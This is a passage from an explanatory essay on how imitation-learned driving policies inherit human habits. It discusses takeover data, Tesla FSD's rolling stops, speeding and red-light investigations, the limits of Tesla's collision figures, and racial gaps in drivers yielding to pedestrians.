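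| Combined method, hardest tenth | 2.59% | 2.01% | 2.81% | 87.6% |

On the hardest scenarios, the combined method failed 38% less often than adversarial imitation. It also covered less distance, so some of the improvement may come from driving more slowly. Over all scenarios it had no advantage. The other cars replayed their recordings and could not react to the agent, which put an agent that drove differently from the human at a disadvantage. In a sample of 40 failures from each method, a replayed car ran into the agent 15 times with the combined method and 6 times with adversarial imitation.

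These failure rates come from older systems, but the reward design has a limitation that still matters. The reward would not penalise a car for following one metre behind another at 72 km/h, a headway of 0.05 seconds. Lu and colleagues meant the reward to cover only basic safety and left the rest of good driving to imitation, so the agent has to learn what headway to keep from the human drivers.

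### Learning from drivers who take over

A company with cars on the road can record difficult situations as they occur, because the person in the driver's seat takes over when the system drives badly. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used 11,162 recordings of takeovers from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Most takeovers were not emergencies. Navigation and lane changes accounted for 69% of the raw recordings, and avoiding obstacles for 22%.

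People who take over from a driving system are imperfect teachers. Some take over when the system's plan was reasonable, and copying them discourages good manoeuvres. Others take over too late. The system plans six seconds ahead, so a recorded path that starts two seconds before a takeover contains two seconds of the system's bad driving, then four seconds of the human's correction. Direct imitation trains the system to copy the whole path, so it learns to respond late.

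To get a better target, the researchers shifted the human's correction earlier by 0.5 to 2.5 seconds, in half-second steps. An earlier correction isn't always right, and during one right turn at night some of the shifted paths left the drivable area. The researchers therefore added the system's own 32 candidate plans and three random variations of each, and trained a second network to score all the candidates. This network learned to give higher scores to paths close to those recorded in uneventful driving and after takeovers, and lower scores to the recorded paths that led into a takeover. The researchers replaced a recorded path only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only if a candidate's score was higher by a set margin. They replaced about 34% of the paths in that window.

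The researchers then tested the retrained system in 587 difficult simulated scenarios rebuilt from other takeovers. The original system succeeded in 70.87% of them, direct imitation of the takeovers raised this to 75.30%, and the refined targets raised it to 81.60%. When another car cut in, direct imitation did slightly worse than the original system (84.90% against 86.94%), while the refined version reached 92.65%. In a separate comparison of correction timings, the method succeeded in 81.48% of scenarios with all five shifts but in only 75.25% with the half-second shift alone.

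In one scenario, a pedestrian walked into the car's path. The original system braked at only about 2.5 metres per second squared and hit the pedestrian. The retrained system braked earlier and harder, reaching about 3.8 metres per second squared, and slowed almost to a standstill, which let the pedestrian pass. From 36 km/h, a car needs 20 metres to stop at the lower rate and 13 at the higher one, not counting the extra room gained by braking earlier.

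This is good evidence that human responses to danger become more useful once someone corrects their timing. But the method relies on people noticing when something is wrong. Ren and colleagues treat driving without a takeover as good driving, so if the system follows 0.8 seconds behind the car ahead and the human driver is comfortable with that, the short gap counts as good driving. The test would not reveal the problem either, because it mainly checks for collisions.

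### When the right response breaks another rule

A rule that suits ordinary driving can make the right response to an emergency impossible. Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya (2026) show this in *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* with a simulated toy car on an oval track, where a pedestrian sometimes appears on a crossing at short notice. The teacher is a program that brakes at a random rate between 2 and 3 when it detects the pedestrian, and it hits the pedestrian in 18% of runs.

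The researchers trained policies to imitate this teacher under two constraints. One limits total acceleration, including braking, to 2.5. The other applies when a pedestrian is visible and requires the car to brake at a rate of at least

$$\frac{v^2}{2d}$$

where $v$ is its speed and $d$ the free distance to the pedestrian, less a safety margin. This is the lowest constant rate that stops the car in time. At a speed of 1.8 with a free distance of 0.5, the car has to brake at 3.24, so no policy can satisfy both constraints.

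With only the acceleration limit, the learned policy hit the pedestrian in 31% of runs, far more often than its teacher, because it could not brake hard enough. With both constraints weighted equally, training produced a compromise that fully satisfied neither, and the policy collided in 14% of runs. Progressively weakening the penalty for breaking the acceleration limit, relative to the pedestrian penalty, then gave the pedestrian constraint priority. The resulting policy had no collisions in 2,000 runs and exceeded the acceleration limit only when it had to.

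Under certain mathematical conditions, the method provably satisfies the more important constraint, then breaks the other as little as possible, and only then imitates the teacher as closely as it can. Neural networks do not meet these conditions, and the experiment is very simple. Still, the conflict could easily arise in a real car. An engineer who wants a smooth ride might penalise harsh braking, or remove demonstrations of it as lapses. Because emergencies are rare, either change could improve the average score while removing the harsh braking that matters most in an emergency.

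### Whether more data would be enough

However, emergencies look different from ordinary driving, so a large enough network can learn a separate response to them without driving any worse the rest of the time. Their share of the data would then matter less, as long as there were enough of them. Baniodeh and colleagues had 447,000 hours of driving, which would include almost 9,000 emergencies at the illustrative rate of twenty per 1,000 hours.

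Their results partly support this reply. As they used more computing power to train larger models on more data, the number of failures in simulated driving fell steadily towards a constant above zero. They could not tell whether this constant was a real limit or came from things like the size of the dataset and the simplified description of each scene. Their definition of failure is also a poor test of caution. A run fails if the policy causes a collision or travels much further or much less far than the human driver did, so a policy that slowed down for a danger the human ignored could count as a failure.

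Each further improvement also takes more data. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) reports that Naumann and colleagues found roughly log-linear gains between 16 and 8,192 hours, so each doubling of the data improves performance by about the same amount. The first doubling took 16 more hours of driving, and doubling the largest dataset would take another 8,192.

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines what driving policies learn as their training data grow. The behaviour-cloning policy improved little after about 20,000 nine-second scenes, or 50 hours of driving. That may be a limit of this fairly simple model, since Waymo's models kept improving with far more data. The study also tested whether the policies' internal signals could be used to predict where nearby vehicles would be one to four seconds later. With more data, predictions from the behaviour-cloning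 policy's signals improved, but mostly in easy cases such as vehicles going straight. The policies also got better at ignoring distant vehicles, but in near-collisions they still identified the dangerous vehicle too late. Correcting the mistaken predictions inside the network made its planned path safer, so late recognition seems to be part of the reason the plans were unsafe.

More data of the same kind would not solve the selection problem. If recorded emergencies mostly involve late reactions, a larger sample gives the agent a more accurate picture of late reactions. The easiest data to add may be even worse in this respect, because it records other road users, whom nobody chose for their care. Baniodeh and colleagues found that ten miles of such driving, observed from Waymo's cars, were as useful as two or three miles of demonstrations.

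The choice of data can matter more than the amount. In the Waymo results above, behaviour cloning on the hardest tenth of the recordings failed less often than behaviour cloning on all of them, even when tested on all scenarios. *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that estimates how much each type of driving data improves a rule-following score, then adds whichever type helps most. The method beat the alternatives with up to 80% less data.

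Selection still depends on someone having recorded the right response. Du, Acerbo and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from Demonstrations of Critical Driving Behaviours Using Driver's Risk Field*, warned that adding more ordinary driving data can stop improving imitation, and generated dangerous traffic in simulation instead. *SAFER* goes further by letting half-trained agents crash in simulation while an expert program labels every state with the action it would have taken, which provides the missing corrections without endangering anyone. In the CARLA simulator, that expert learned to drive through reinforcement learning with a hand-designed reward, so how much caution agents can learn from it depends on what its designers chose to reward.

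## Tesla's driving system: human habits, traffic law and the choice of examples

Designers also decide what a commercial system may do on public roads, and in Tesla's case it is hard to tell their decisions from habits the system has learned. The company's driving software was called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, until Tesla changed its European name to Tesla Assisted Driving in late 2026. The car steers, brakes and changes lanes in cities and on highways, but the human driver must watch the road and remains legally responsible.

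Regulators, journalists and road-safety groups have collected reports that cars using Tesla's driving system speed, roll through stop signs and run red lights. The system may have learned these habits from human drivers, who do the same things. A car can also break a rule because an engineer programmed it to, because the driver chose a setting that allows it, or because the system misread a sign.

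### A rolling stop written by engineers

In October 2020 Tesla sent a small group of early users an update that let their cars roll through stop signs at all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph (2.5 metres per second). All-way stops are American junctions where drivers on every road must stop before they go on.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla submitted to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), lists the conditions under which the car could enter a junction without stopping completely. The driver had to have enabled the function, and the car had to be moving below 5.6 mph with a good enough view. Every road into the junction needed a speed limit of 30 mph or less, and the system had to have detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. If any condition was not met, the car came to a complete stop.

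Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 to discuss the function, then decided to recall the 53,822 cars that had the software. The recall was a free update that disabled the function. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries, but acknowledged in the report that entering a junction without stopping may increase the risk of a collision.

Engineers write lists of thresholds like this one. A network trained by behaviour cloning would have learned a general tendency to roll, and might not have stopped for a cyclist. The recall therefore shows people deliberately copying a human habit, not imitation learning passing on lapses.

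The engineered version may have been safer than the human habit. A car moving at 2.5 metres per second needs only about a metre to stop if it brakes at 3 metres per second squared, although this helps a cyclist only if the system detects them. Tesla could also remove the engineered version easily. If a network had learned the habit from thousands of recordings, Tesla would have had to retrain the network on different examples or override the habit with a rule.

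### Choosing clips for the network

Tesla then moved to a network that learns from human driving, a change Walter Isaacson describes in his biography *Elon Musk* (2023). Staff graded video clips of people driving, and Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told them to look for what a "five-star Uber driver" would do. The clips with good grades became the demonstrations. Isaacson writes that stop signs were difficult because human drivers tend not to stop completely at them.

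Grading clips can help choose better teachers, but the result depends on the graders' standard. Uber passengers notice harsh braking and wrong turns, but few would take off a star because the driver rolled through an empty junction at walking pace or kept up with traffic slightly over the limit.

Suppose 1,000 clips show cars at stop signs, and only 100 show a full stop. If graders keep the smoothest half, and smoothness is unrelated to stopping, about 50 of the 500 remaining clips will show a full stop, still one in ten. If full stops feel slightly less smooth, the share falls. Grading fixes the habit only if the graders reject rolling stops, which means discarding 900 of the 1,000 clips.

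Business Insider reported in 2024 that Tesla had told some annotators, the staff who mark up the video, to ignore certain road signs. A clip of a driver disobeying one of those signs could then pass as good driving, and the network might learn the violation even if most of the recorded drivers obeyed. Business Insider did not connect the instruction to any particular fault in the cars.

More recent testimony comes from a Reuters investigation, which the insurance magazine Carrier Management carried in May 2026. Reuters interviewed a former Tesla self-driving engineer and nine former data labellers who had annotated good and bad driving for the company. Five of the labellers said the clips regularly showed cars speeding under FSD, and that engineers and others above them treated this as a low priority. Four former employees said new projects often followed news reports or social media posts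 about a mistake. One such project dealt with railway crossings. Two employees said each update improved some behaviour and made other behaviour worse.

Reuters did not see the videos, and the labellers saw only the clips that managers assigned to them, so the labellers' accounts cannot show how often the cars fail. They are better evidence of Tesla's priorities. A system can keep speeding without anyone deciding that it should, if its developers always fix other faults first.

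Tesla describes the training more favourably in *Article 39*, its online dashboard of evidence for European regulators. The dashboard states that the network learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans", and lists safe distances and respect for traffic rules among the "natural emergent properties" of this learning. If that is right, a network can learn goals that nobody wrote down from well-chosen demonstrations. But the dashboard also contains a request for permission to exceed speed limits. Either the network did not learn to obey speed limits, or Tesla does not think that high-quality driving always requires it.

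### Speeding

One of the five exemptions that Tesla sought from the UN regulation on driver assistance would let the system raise its maximum speed to suit the surrounding traffic, even above the limit it has detected. Tesla calls this function Contextual Max Speed in Europe. It also offers a Speed Offset that lets drivers set their own margin above the limit, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal (2026). The Finnish regulator Traficom describes the contextual function more narrowly, as adapting the car's speed to other traffic when the detected limit is uncertain or inaccurate.

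American drivers choose among modes called Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. These replaced a speed offset that drivers could set themselves. A reviewer at Electrek was annoyed by the change and found that Sloth drives below the limit. One of the former labellers told Reuters that after Tesla introduced Mad Max, staff regularly saw Teslas going 20 to 30 mph over the limit.

At least some of the speeding is therefore deliberate, because Tesla built functions that allow it and drivers choose how much to allow. The network may still have learned from people which speed to drive at below the maximum these functions permit, since recorded human driving contains plenty of speeding. The clearest evidence of copying would be a car that speeds on an empty road when it has read the limit correctly and the driver has allowed no margin. None of the following tests isolates that case.

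Tesla's own study covers 708 randomly selected samples of European driving in which the system exceeded the detected limit. Tesla reports that the car drove at or below the median speed of surrounding traffic in 98% of what it calls high-speed cases. In 99.9% of cases, it went no faster than the fastest vehicle around it. If the 99.9% figure refers to all 708 samples, there was about one exception.

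The study supports Tesla's claim that the cars mostly stay within the flow of traffic. It cannot show how often they speed, because it sampled only cases of speeding. It also does not establish why they speed, since a network that had copied human speeds would behave much like one that engineers had designed to match the speed of traffic.

The Belgian group Johanna.be, which campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, tested the system on slower streets over three days in July 2026, covering about 400 km (Reuters in Claims Journal, *Tesla’s Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds*, 2026). According to the group's summary, *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (johanna.be, 2026), the car exceeded the limit on 55% of the 30 km/h sections tested in the Brussels region and averaged 44 km/h on those sections. In residential zones, it exceeded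 the 20 km/h limit in 42% of the cases examined.

These speeds seem more likely to come from an error in working out which limit applies than from a habit copied from careless human drivers. In many cases the car correctly recognised the 30 km/h sign but then displayed a limit of 50. If the car was using that limit, driving at 44 was within it. Average speeds were even higher in free-flowing traffic, so pressure from slower or denser traffic does little to explain them.

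A local driver would be unlikely to make this error all over the city. The Brussels-Capital Region's *Brussels, City 30* explains that 30 km/h is the general rule there, with higher limits only on certain major roads. The network may also have learned from people to drive fast on such streets, since the test cannot separate the two influences. It was a small test by a campaigning group. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority that first approved the system in Europe, replied that it would consider the report as part of its monitoring.

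Tests in Australia support the same conclusion. Researchers at the University of Queensland (2026) tested a Tesla with FSD on the road for 100 days. They had to intervene more than 90% of the time at time-restricted speed limits, such as those in school zones. The car did once slow down for a school zone, but in the evening, long after school hours. Few human drivers would have taught it to do that, so it looks more like a failure to read or apply the hours on the sign. Many of the car's mistakes surprised the researchers because an experienced driver would not have made them. For example, it weaved from side to side almost every time it crossed one small bridge.

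A petition also accuses Tesla's robotaxis of speeding in active school zones. NHTSA opened a file on it in October 2026, according to the agency's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), but had yet to decide whether to grant it. The petition includes three links to video and mentions no crashes. If the allegation is true, the cause could be a misread sign, a learned habit or a speed that Tesla selected, but not an owner's choice of setting, as it could be in a passenger car.

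In the Belgian test, the car also tried repeatedly to overtake cyclists on cycle streets, where Belgian law forbids it. Passing a cyclist with enough room is lawful on most roads, so a network could learn to do it from considerate drivers and then do it in the wrong place. Johanna.be found that the system did not recognise the rules that apply on these streets. *Flanders allows Tesla’s FSD Supervised on public roads (update)* (newmobility.news, 2026) reports that Swedish and Finnish officials argue that Tesla's training data lean heavily towards Californian roads, which are poor preparation for narrow European streets and months of snow.

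In the same test, the car was generally cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists, and often gave way to them. If the speeding came from demonstrations by generally careless drivers, we would expect carelessness here too. The combination of speeding and courtesy makes more sense if the graders rewarded courtesy and smoothness but paid less attention to speed limits, if the network drives considerately but has no information about the speed limit, or if both are true.

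### Red lights and wrong lanes

NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) opened investigation PE25012, which covers an estimated 2.9 million cars. At the start, in October 2025, the agency counted 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires, with 23 people injured and none killed.

Many of the reports involved red lights. NHTSA had 18 complaints and one media report in which a car allegedly failed to stop fully, stay stopped, or detect and display the signal correctly. In six other cases, a car entered a junction against a red light and then crashed, and four of those crashes caused injuries. An overlapping group of reports describes cars that turned into lanes of oncoming traffic, crossed double yellow lines or tried to enter a road past wrong-way signs.

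Human drivers run red lights too, usually because they misjudge a changing signal or are not paying attention. But at least some of the Teslas that crashed seem to have stopped completely and then driven into the junction while the light was still red, which would be an odd habit to learn from people. The network could have overgeneralised from lawful right turns on red, which American drivers make after stopping, or responded to cars moving in the next lane. In either case, it would have learned the wrong lesson from drivers who did nothing wrong. These explanations are speculative, and a misread signal would produce the same behaviour.

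Several of the incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there. This cluster suggests that something about the junction, such as the position of its signals, confused the system. If the network had copied a general willingness to run red lights, the incidents would be more widely scattered. Driving into oncoming lanes past wrong-way signs is even less likely to come from the demonstrations, since graders looking for five-star driving are unlikely to have kept such clips.

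NHTSA has asked Tesla for data that could settle the matter. Its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent that December, cites 62 complaints, 14 mandatory crash reports from manufacturers and 4 media reports. For each alleged crash, it requests a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline must include how the system classified the signals, signs and lane markings, whether the classification was correct, whether it conflicted with the system's map, and what the system planned to do.

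The fault lies in perception if the logs show that the system classified a red light as green, and in the driving policy if they show that it registered the red light and planned to go anyway. In the second case, the training clips would be worth searching for similar behaviour. In May 2026, Reuters counted the investigation among four that NHTSA still had open into Tesla's driver-assistance systems. Until Tesla's answers or the agency's findings are public, perception failure is the better-supported explanation for some of the red-light cases, and the cause of the rest is unknown.

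Some other faults described in the Reuters interviews also look like failures of recognition. Five former employees said teams worked specifically on the system's trouble recognising school buses, which US drivers must stop for when children are getting on or off. Employees also described cars failing to pull over for emergency vehicles. Both situations are uncommon, so the demonstrations may have contained too few examples of them.

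Early accounts of a crash can mislead. In June 2026, a Tesla in the US ran into a house and killed a woman inside, and people suspected the software. The following month, Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) reported that, according to federal investigators, the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down. Neither a copied habit nor a misread signal seems to have caused the crash.

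### What the collision figures measure

Tesla responds to many of these criticisms by saying that its cars crash less with FSD. On the dashboard, it compares cars driving with FSD in North America with Teslas driven manually with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, switched on. With FSD, the rate of major collisions was 40% to 69% lower, depending on the type of road, and the rate of minor collisions was 48% to 59% lower. Automatic emergency braking also came on 74% to 84% less often.

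If the network had inherited the average owner's following distances and reactions, we would expect emergency braking to be about as frequent with FSD as when owners drive. The large difference is some evidence that choosing good clips, and whatever else Tesla does in training, produced a driver more careful than the average owner. The evidence is weak, however, because the people who use FSD, and the times when they use it, may not be typical.

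Tesla says its comparisons account for the type of road, but not for traffic density, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation. Owners decide when to switch the system on, and they may well drive manually in heavy rain or confusing roadworks. Tesla calls the results "observational associations" and warns against treating them as causal estimates. A human also supervises the system and can prevent a crash by taking over, so the figures reflect the driver and the system together. Two of the former employees told Reuters they had watched clips of drivers taking over at the last second when FSD failed to recognise pedestrians in a crosswalk.

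Tesla's engineering cars covered more than 793,000 miles in eight European countries without a collision that Tesla attributed to the system. With no such collisions in that distance, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3 divided by 793,000, or one collision every 264,000 miles. The distance is too short to show much about serious crashes, and trained staff were watching the road. Tesla also reports more than 230,000 tests of single encounters, such as a roundabout or a crosswalk, on fixed routes in six European cities, with a pass rate over 99% and no safety-critical events.

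RDW used its own tests as well as Tesla's data. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs by the agency, and a comparison between test cars with the system and recent Teslas without it.

The Reuters investigation in Carrier Management criticises different figures, which Tesla has used in public. Company leaders had said that FSD was ten times safer than a human driver. To get this number, Tesla compared its own crashes in which airbags deployed with federal data on all crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, which include many milder ones. Marco Benedetti, a researcher at the University of Michigan and former NHTSA statistician, redid the comparison using only airbag crashes on both sides, and the factor of ten fell to about three.

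Even the factor of three would not show that the system is three times safer. Teslas on US roads are 4.1 years old on average, compared with 12.8 years for all vehicles, and newer cars have better safety equipment whoever is driving. Tesla also counted only crashes that happened while the system was on or within five seconds after it was switched off, while the US government requires reports of crashes up to 30 seconds after.

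The European dashboard avoids the problem of older cars by comparing Teslas with Teslas, but it does not account for when owners choose to use the system. Low collision figures also would not rule out inherited lapses, since people keep speeding and rolling through stops precisely because they usually do so without crashing.

### Keeping to the limit or keeping up with traffic

People disagree about whether a car that speeds along with everyone else is doing anything wrong. Supporters of matching the traffic point out that a car doing exactly 50 km/h among others doing 60 is a nuisance, and perhaps a danger, because drivers come up behind it quickly and try to get past. Research by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre gives them some support. The Centre told a UN working party that roads where vehicle speeds vary a lot have more crashes, according to minutes published by GlobalAutoRegs.

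But the researchers did not conclude that everyone should speed together. They argued that managing the speed of all vehicles works better than managing the speed of a few. Simple arithmetic shows why the number of law-abiding cars matters. Suppose a share $p$ of the cars on a road keeps to 50 km/h, while the rest drive at 60. The variance of their speeds is

$$p(1-p)\times 10^2$$

which is 9 when a tenth of the cars keep to the limit, 25 when half do, and 9 again when nine-tenths do. The first cautious cars increase the variation, but it disappears once everyone drives at 50. If each new car matches the traffic instead, the variation stays low and the speed stays at 60. The calculation ignores the fact that on a road with one lane in each direction, a single car at 50 slows everyone behind it. In that case the variation could fall much sooner, although there might also be more overtaking.

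Opponents worry about manufacturers turning a common violation into a feature. In a letter of April 2026, the Swedish Transport Administration warned that letting automated systems systematically exceed the speed limit could undermine the law and the safety benefits expected from automation. It recommended voting against EU-wide approval unless Tesla removed the function, as Reuters reported in Claims Journal. In *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, also called for the rejection of both speed functions.

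Pedestrians gain nothing from a car that matches the speed of other cars. At the speeds in the Belgian test, if a driver reacts after one second and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, a car doing 30 km/h stops within 12.7 metres. A car doing 44 km/h travels 12.2 metres before it starts to brake, so it would hit a person standing 12.7 metres away at about 43 km/h. With a reaction time of half a second, the faster car would still be doing about 38 km/h where the slower car stops. Johanna.be cites the World Health Organization's estimate that a pedestrian is almost six times as likely to die when hit at 44 km/h as at 30 km/h.

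The case for matching the speed of traffic is therefore stronger on a motorway, where nobody is on foot and large differences in speed are dangerous, than on a residential street. A system could follow different rules on each, but it would have to identify the kind of road and the speed limit, which Tesla's system has had trouble doing.

Several regulators have accepted the speeding because a human remains in charge. An Estonian official told Reuters that speeding was a concern, but that the country had approved the system because the driver is ultimately responsible. Denmark's road authority also holds the driver responsible for keeping to the limit. In its manual, Tesla tells drivers not to rely on the system alone for speed limits. This arrangement works less well if the screen shows a limit of 50 in a 30 zone, because the system is then giving wrong information to the driver who is supposed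 to catch its error.

Tesla has since moved closer to its critics' position. Afonso (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* that in November 2026 RDW approved changes the company had requested, including a cut from 50% to 10% in how far the system can exceed European speed limits. The system's highest permitted speed falls from 75 to 55 km/h where the limit is 50, and from 45 to 33 where it is 30. But if the system still takes the limit in a 30 zone to be 50, it could drive through at 55.

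The member states had been due to discuss the system on 6 October but not to vote on it (Loupia, 2026, *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne*). ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) gives 15 December as a possible date for the vote. Approval needs 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The Danish road authority expects that if they reject the system, the provisional Dutch approval and the national approvals that depend on it will lapse after six months.

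## How unfair treatment is copied from human decisions

Anyone who knows the speed limit can tell from a single recording that a driver is speeding, but unfair treatment is much harder to see. If a driver doesn't stop for someone waiting at the kerb, the driver may have been too close, may not have noticed the person, or may have had no legal duty to stop. Unfairness appears only when we compare many drivers and find that they stop less often for some groups than for others.

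Unfair treatment is also harder to remove from the data than unsafe driving. An engineer can delete every demonstration with a headway below one second, but if drivers stop for 59% of one group and 49% of another, no single demonstration is the unfair one. Even having an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 390 encounters with each group.

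### Measures of fairness

*Learning Fairness from Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Blandin and Kash, 2024) defines two common measures of fairness. Demographic parity requires that the same share of each group receives the favourable decision. Equal opportunity requires equal shares only among people who qualify for that decision. A stricter measure, equalised odds, also requires equal shares among people who do not qualify, so that qualified people are wrongly refused at the same rate in each group, and unqualified people are wrongly accepted at the same rate.

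Suppose a car passes 100 people from group A and 100 from group B standing at the kerb. In group A, 80 want to cross and 20 are waiting for a bus. In group B, 40 want to cross and 60 are waiting. In both groups, the car stops for 90% of the people who want to cross and, by mistake, for 10% of the others. Its error rates are the same for both groups, but it stops for 74 people in group A and only 42 in group B, so it fails demographic parity.

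In general, if a share $p$ of a group qualifies, and the policy favours a share $t$ of those who qualify and $f$ of those who do not, the share of the whole group that it favours is

$$f+(t-f)\,p$$

When $p$ differs between groups, a policy with equal error rates satisfies demographic parity only if $t=f$, meaning it stops as often for people at the bus stop as for people who want to cross.

Demographic parity can also hide unfair treatment. A car that stops for 50 people in each of two equally sized groups satisfies it, even if the car stops for all 40 people in group B who want to cross but only 50 of the 80 who want to cross in group A. For yielding, equal opportunity therefore seems the better measure. The choice is harder for university admissions, where the judgement of who is qualified may be biased.

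### Whether drivers yield less often to Black pedestrians

Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2014), in *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, sent three Black and three White men to a marked crosswalk without traffic lights in Portland, Oregon. The men were in their twenties, had similar builds and wore identical clothes. One at a time, they stepped up to the kerb, faced the oncoming cars and waited. Oregon law requires drivers to stop only once a pedestrian has stepped into the road, so the experiment measured courtesy rather than obedience to the law.

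In 88 crossings, an average of 2.02 cars passed the Black pedestrians before one stopped, compared with 0.98 for the White pedestrians. The Black pedestrians waited an average of 9.79 seconds and the White pedestrians 7.40 seconds. The first car stopped for 48.8% of the Black pedestrians and 55.6% of the White pedestrians, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap was clearer among the cars behind, with two or more cars passing in 45.2% of the Black pedestrians' crossings and 22.2% of the White pedestrians'. Goddard and colleagues suggest that drivers may have copied the car ahead.

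With only three men in each group, each crossing about 15 times, some of the difference could come from how individual men stood or looked at drivers. In *Racial Bias in Drivers' Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, Kahn, McMahon and colleagues (2017) used more pedestrians, including women, at another Portland junction. They ran the experiment before and after the city painted a crosswalk there and added signs and a stop line.

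Before the change, the first car stopped in only 9 of 319 crossings, with little difference between the groups. Fairness measures capture differences between groups, not how well anyone is treated, so a driver who stops for nobody satisfies all three measures.

With the crosswalk marked, the first car stopped for 59% of White pedestrians and 49% of Black pedestrians. Waiting time did not differ significantly, so that part of the earlier result did not replicate. Cars that stopped for Black pedestrians more often stopped beyond the line, and therefore closer to the pedestrian. Of the cars that stopped for Black men, 71% did this, compared with 48% of those that stopped for White men. The drivers' race and sex made no detectable difference, although few drivers were people of colour. Only one Black woman completed this part of the experiment, but the racial gap in first-car stops remained when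 Kahn and colleagues left out her crossings.

Results from Las Vegas are more mixed. In *Examining racial bias as a potential factor in pedestrian crashes* (2017), one Black woman and one White woman took turns crossing in a high-income and a low-income neighbourhood. According to the researchers' university, UNLV, drivers in the high-income area stopped slightly more often for the Black woman while she waited at the kerb (55% against 47%). But once she was in the road, at least one car drove through the crosswalk in 20.6% of her crossings, compared with 2.9% of the White woman's. Each woman made roughly 30 crossings, so the difference is about seven crossings against one. The low-income area had no significant gap. The experiment cannot separate race from any other difference between the two women, such as walking speed.

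Coughenour, Abelar and colleagues (2020) observed 461 cars in Las Vegas for a later study, *Estimated Car Cost as a Predictor of Driver Yielding Behaviors for Pedestrians*. They report that 31.17% yielded to White pedestrians and 24.78% to others. The odds of yielding also fell by 3% for each additional $1,000 of the car's value. If that trend holds over a wide range of prices, the odds would be a little over half as high for a car worth $20,000 more. A company that collected demonstrations from owners of expensive cars might then record less yielding overall, though other research has found no link between yielding and a car's status.

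The largest of these studies, *Disparities in Pedestrian Crossing and Driver Yielding Behaviors* by Haddad, Podnar and colleagues, used ordinary pedestrians instead of actors. It analysed 2,767 encounters between pedestrians and vehicles, filmed at two junctions in Austin, Texas. Drivers failed to yield to 12.5% of pedestrians with light skin, 16.2% with medium skin and 16.9% with dark skin. After adjusting for factors such as the time of day and whether the pedestrian was crossing illegally, the researchers estimated that drivers were 22.1% more likely to fail to yield to pedestrians with medium or dark skin than to those with light skin.

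The gaps by age and apparent homelessness were larger. Drivers failed to yield to 23.2% of pedestrians who looked over 40, compared with 11.5% of young adults. They failed to yield to 39.7% of people with visible signs of homelessness, although this figure comes from only about 58 encounters. An engineer who compared treatment only by race would miss both gaps.

There is fairly good evidence that American drivers yield less readily to Black pedestrians, because the gap appears both in staged crossings and in ordinary traffic. The size of the gap is much less certain and probably varies with the road.

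### What a policy that copied these drivers would do

Suppose a policy learns the rates from the marked crosswalk in Portland and stops for 59% of White pedestrians and 49% of Black pedestrians. If every car on the road used this policy and each decided independently, an average of

$$\frac{1-q}{q}$$

cars would pass before one stopped, where $q$ is the probability of stopping. That gives 0.69 cars for White pedestrians and 1.04 for Black pedestrians. Two or more cars would pass in 17% of the White pedestrians' crossings and 26% of the Black pedestrians'.

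This policy chooses at random in the same proportions as the drivers. A second policy that takes the drivers' most common action every time would always stop for White pedestrians, because most drivers did, and never stop for Black pedestrians, because slightly fewer than half did. The gap would grow from 10 percentage points to 100, even though the second policy matches the drivers' decisions more often than the random one does.

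Both examples assume that the policy can tell the groups apart. A policy that uses camera images may be able to, since skin colour is visible in them. Other policies receive only a list of objects with their positions and speeds, but even they may have inputs that correlate with race, such as location.

In a hypothetical city with two neighbourhoods of equal size, 80% of pedestrians in the north are White and 20% are Black, and in the south the proportions are reversed. Drivers everywhere stop for 59% of White pedestrians and 49% of Black pedestrians. A policy trained to imitate these drivers, with only the neighbourhood as input, learns to stop 57% of the time in the north and 51% in the south. Across the city, it stops for 55.8% of White pedestrians and 52.2% of Black pedestrians.

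Leaving out race reduces the gap from 10 points to 3.6. Within each neighbourhood the policy treats everyone alike, so a test at a single crosswalk would not reveal the gap. If other inputs, such as the time of day, help predict the pedestrian's race, the gap widens again towards 10 points.

In this city, a policy that always took the most common action would stop for everyone, because drivers stop more than half the time in both neighbourhoods. It would be fairer and more considerate than the drivers it learned from. But if drivers stopped 55% of the time in the north and 45% in the south, the policy would never stop in the south.

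Location can also create a racial gap in yielding when drivers have no racial bias. They may yield less in one neighbourhood because its roads are wider and faster, and a policy that copies them will disadvantage whoever walks there most. In the first Las Vegas study, the first car stopped 70.7% of the time at the low-income crosswalk and 51.5% of the time at the high-income one, where the speed limit was 10 mph higher. A policy that copied those rates would yield more often in the poorer area.

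Beliveau, Haddad and colleagues, in a short summary of the Austin study, warn that training on biased data could produce detection systems that encode existing disparities. The transfer of this racial gap to self-driving cars is a prediction, because the crosswalk studies all measured human drivers and none tested a trained driving policy.

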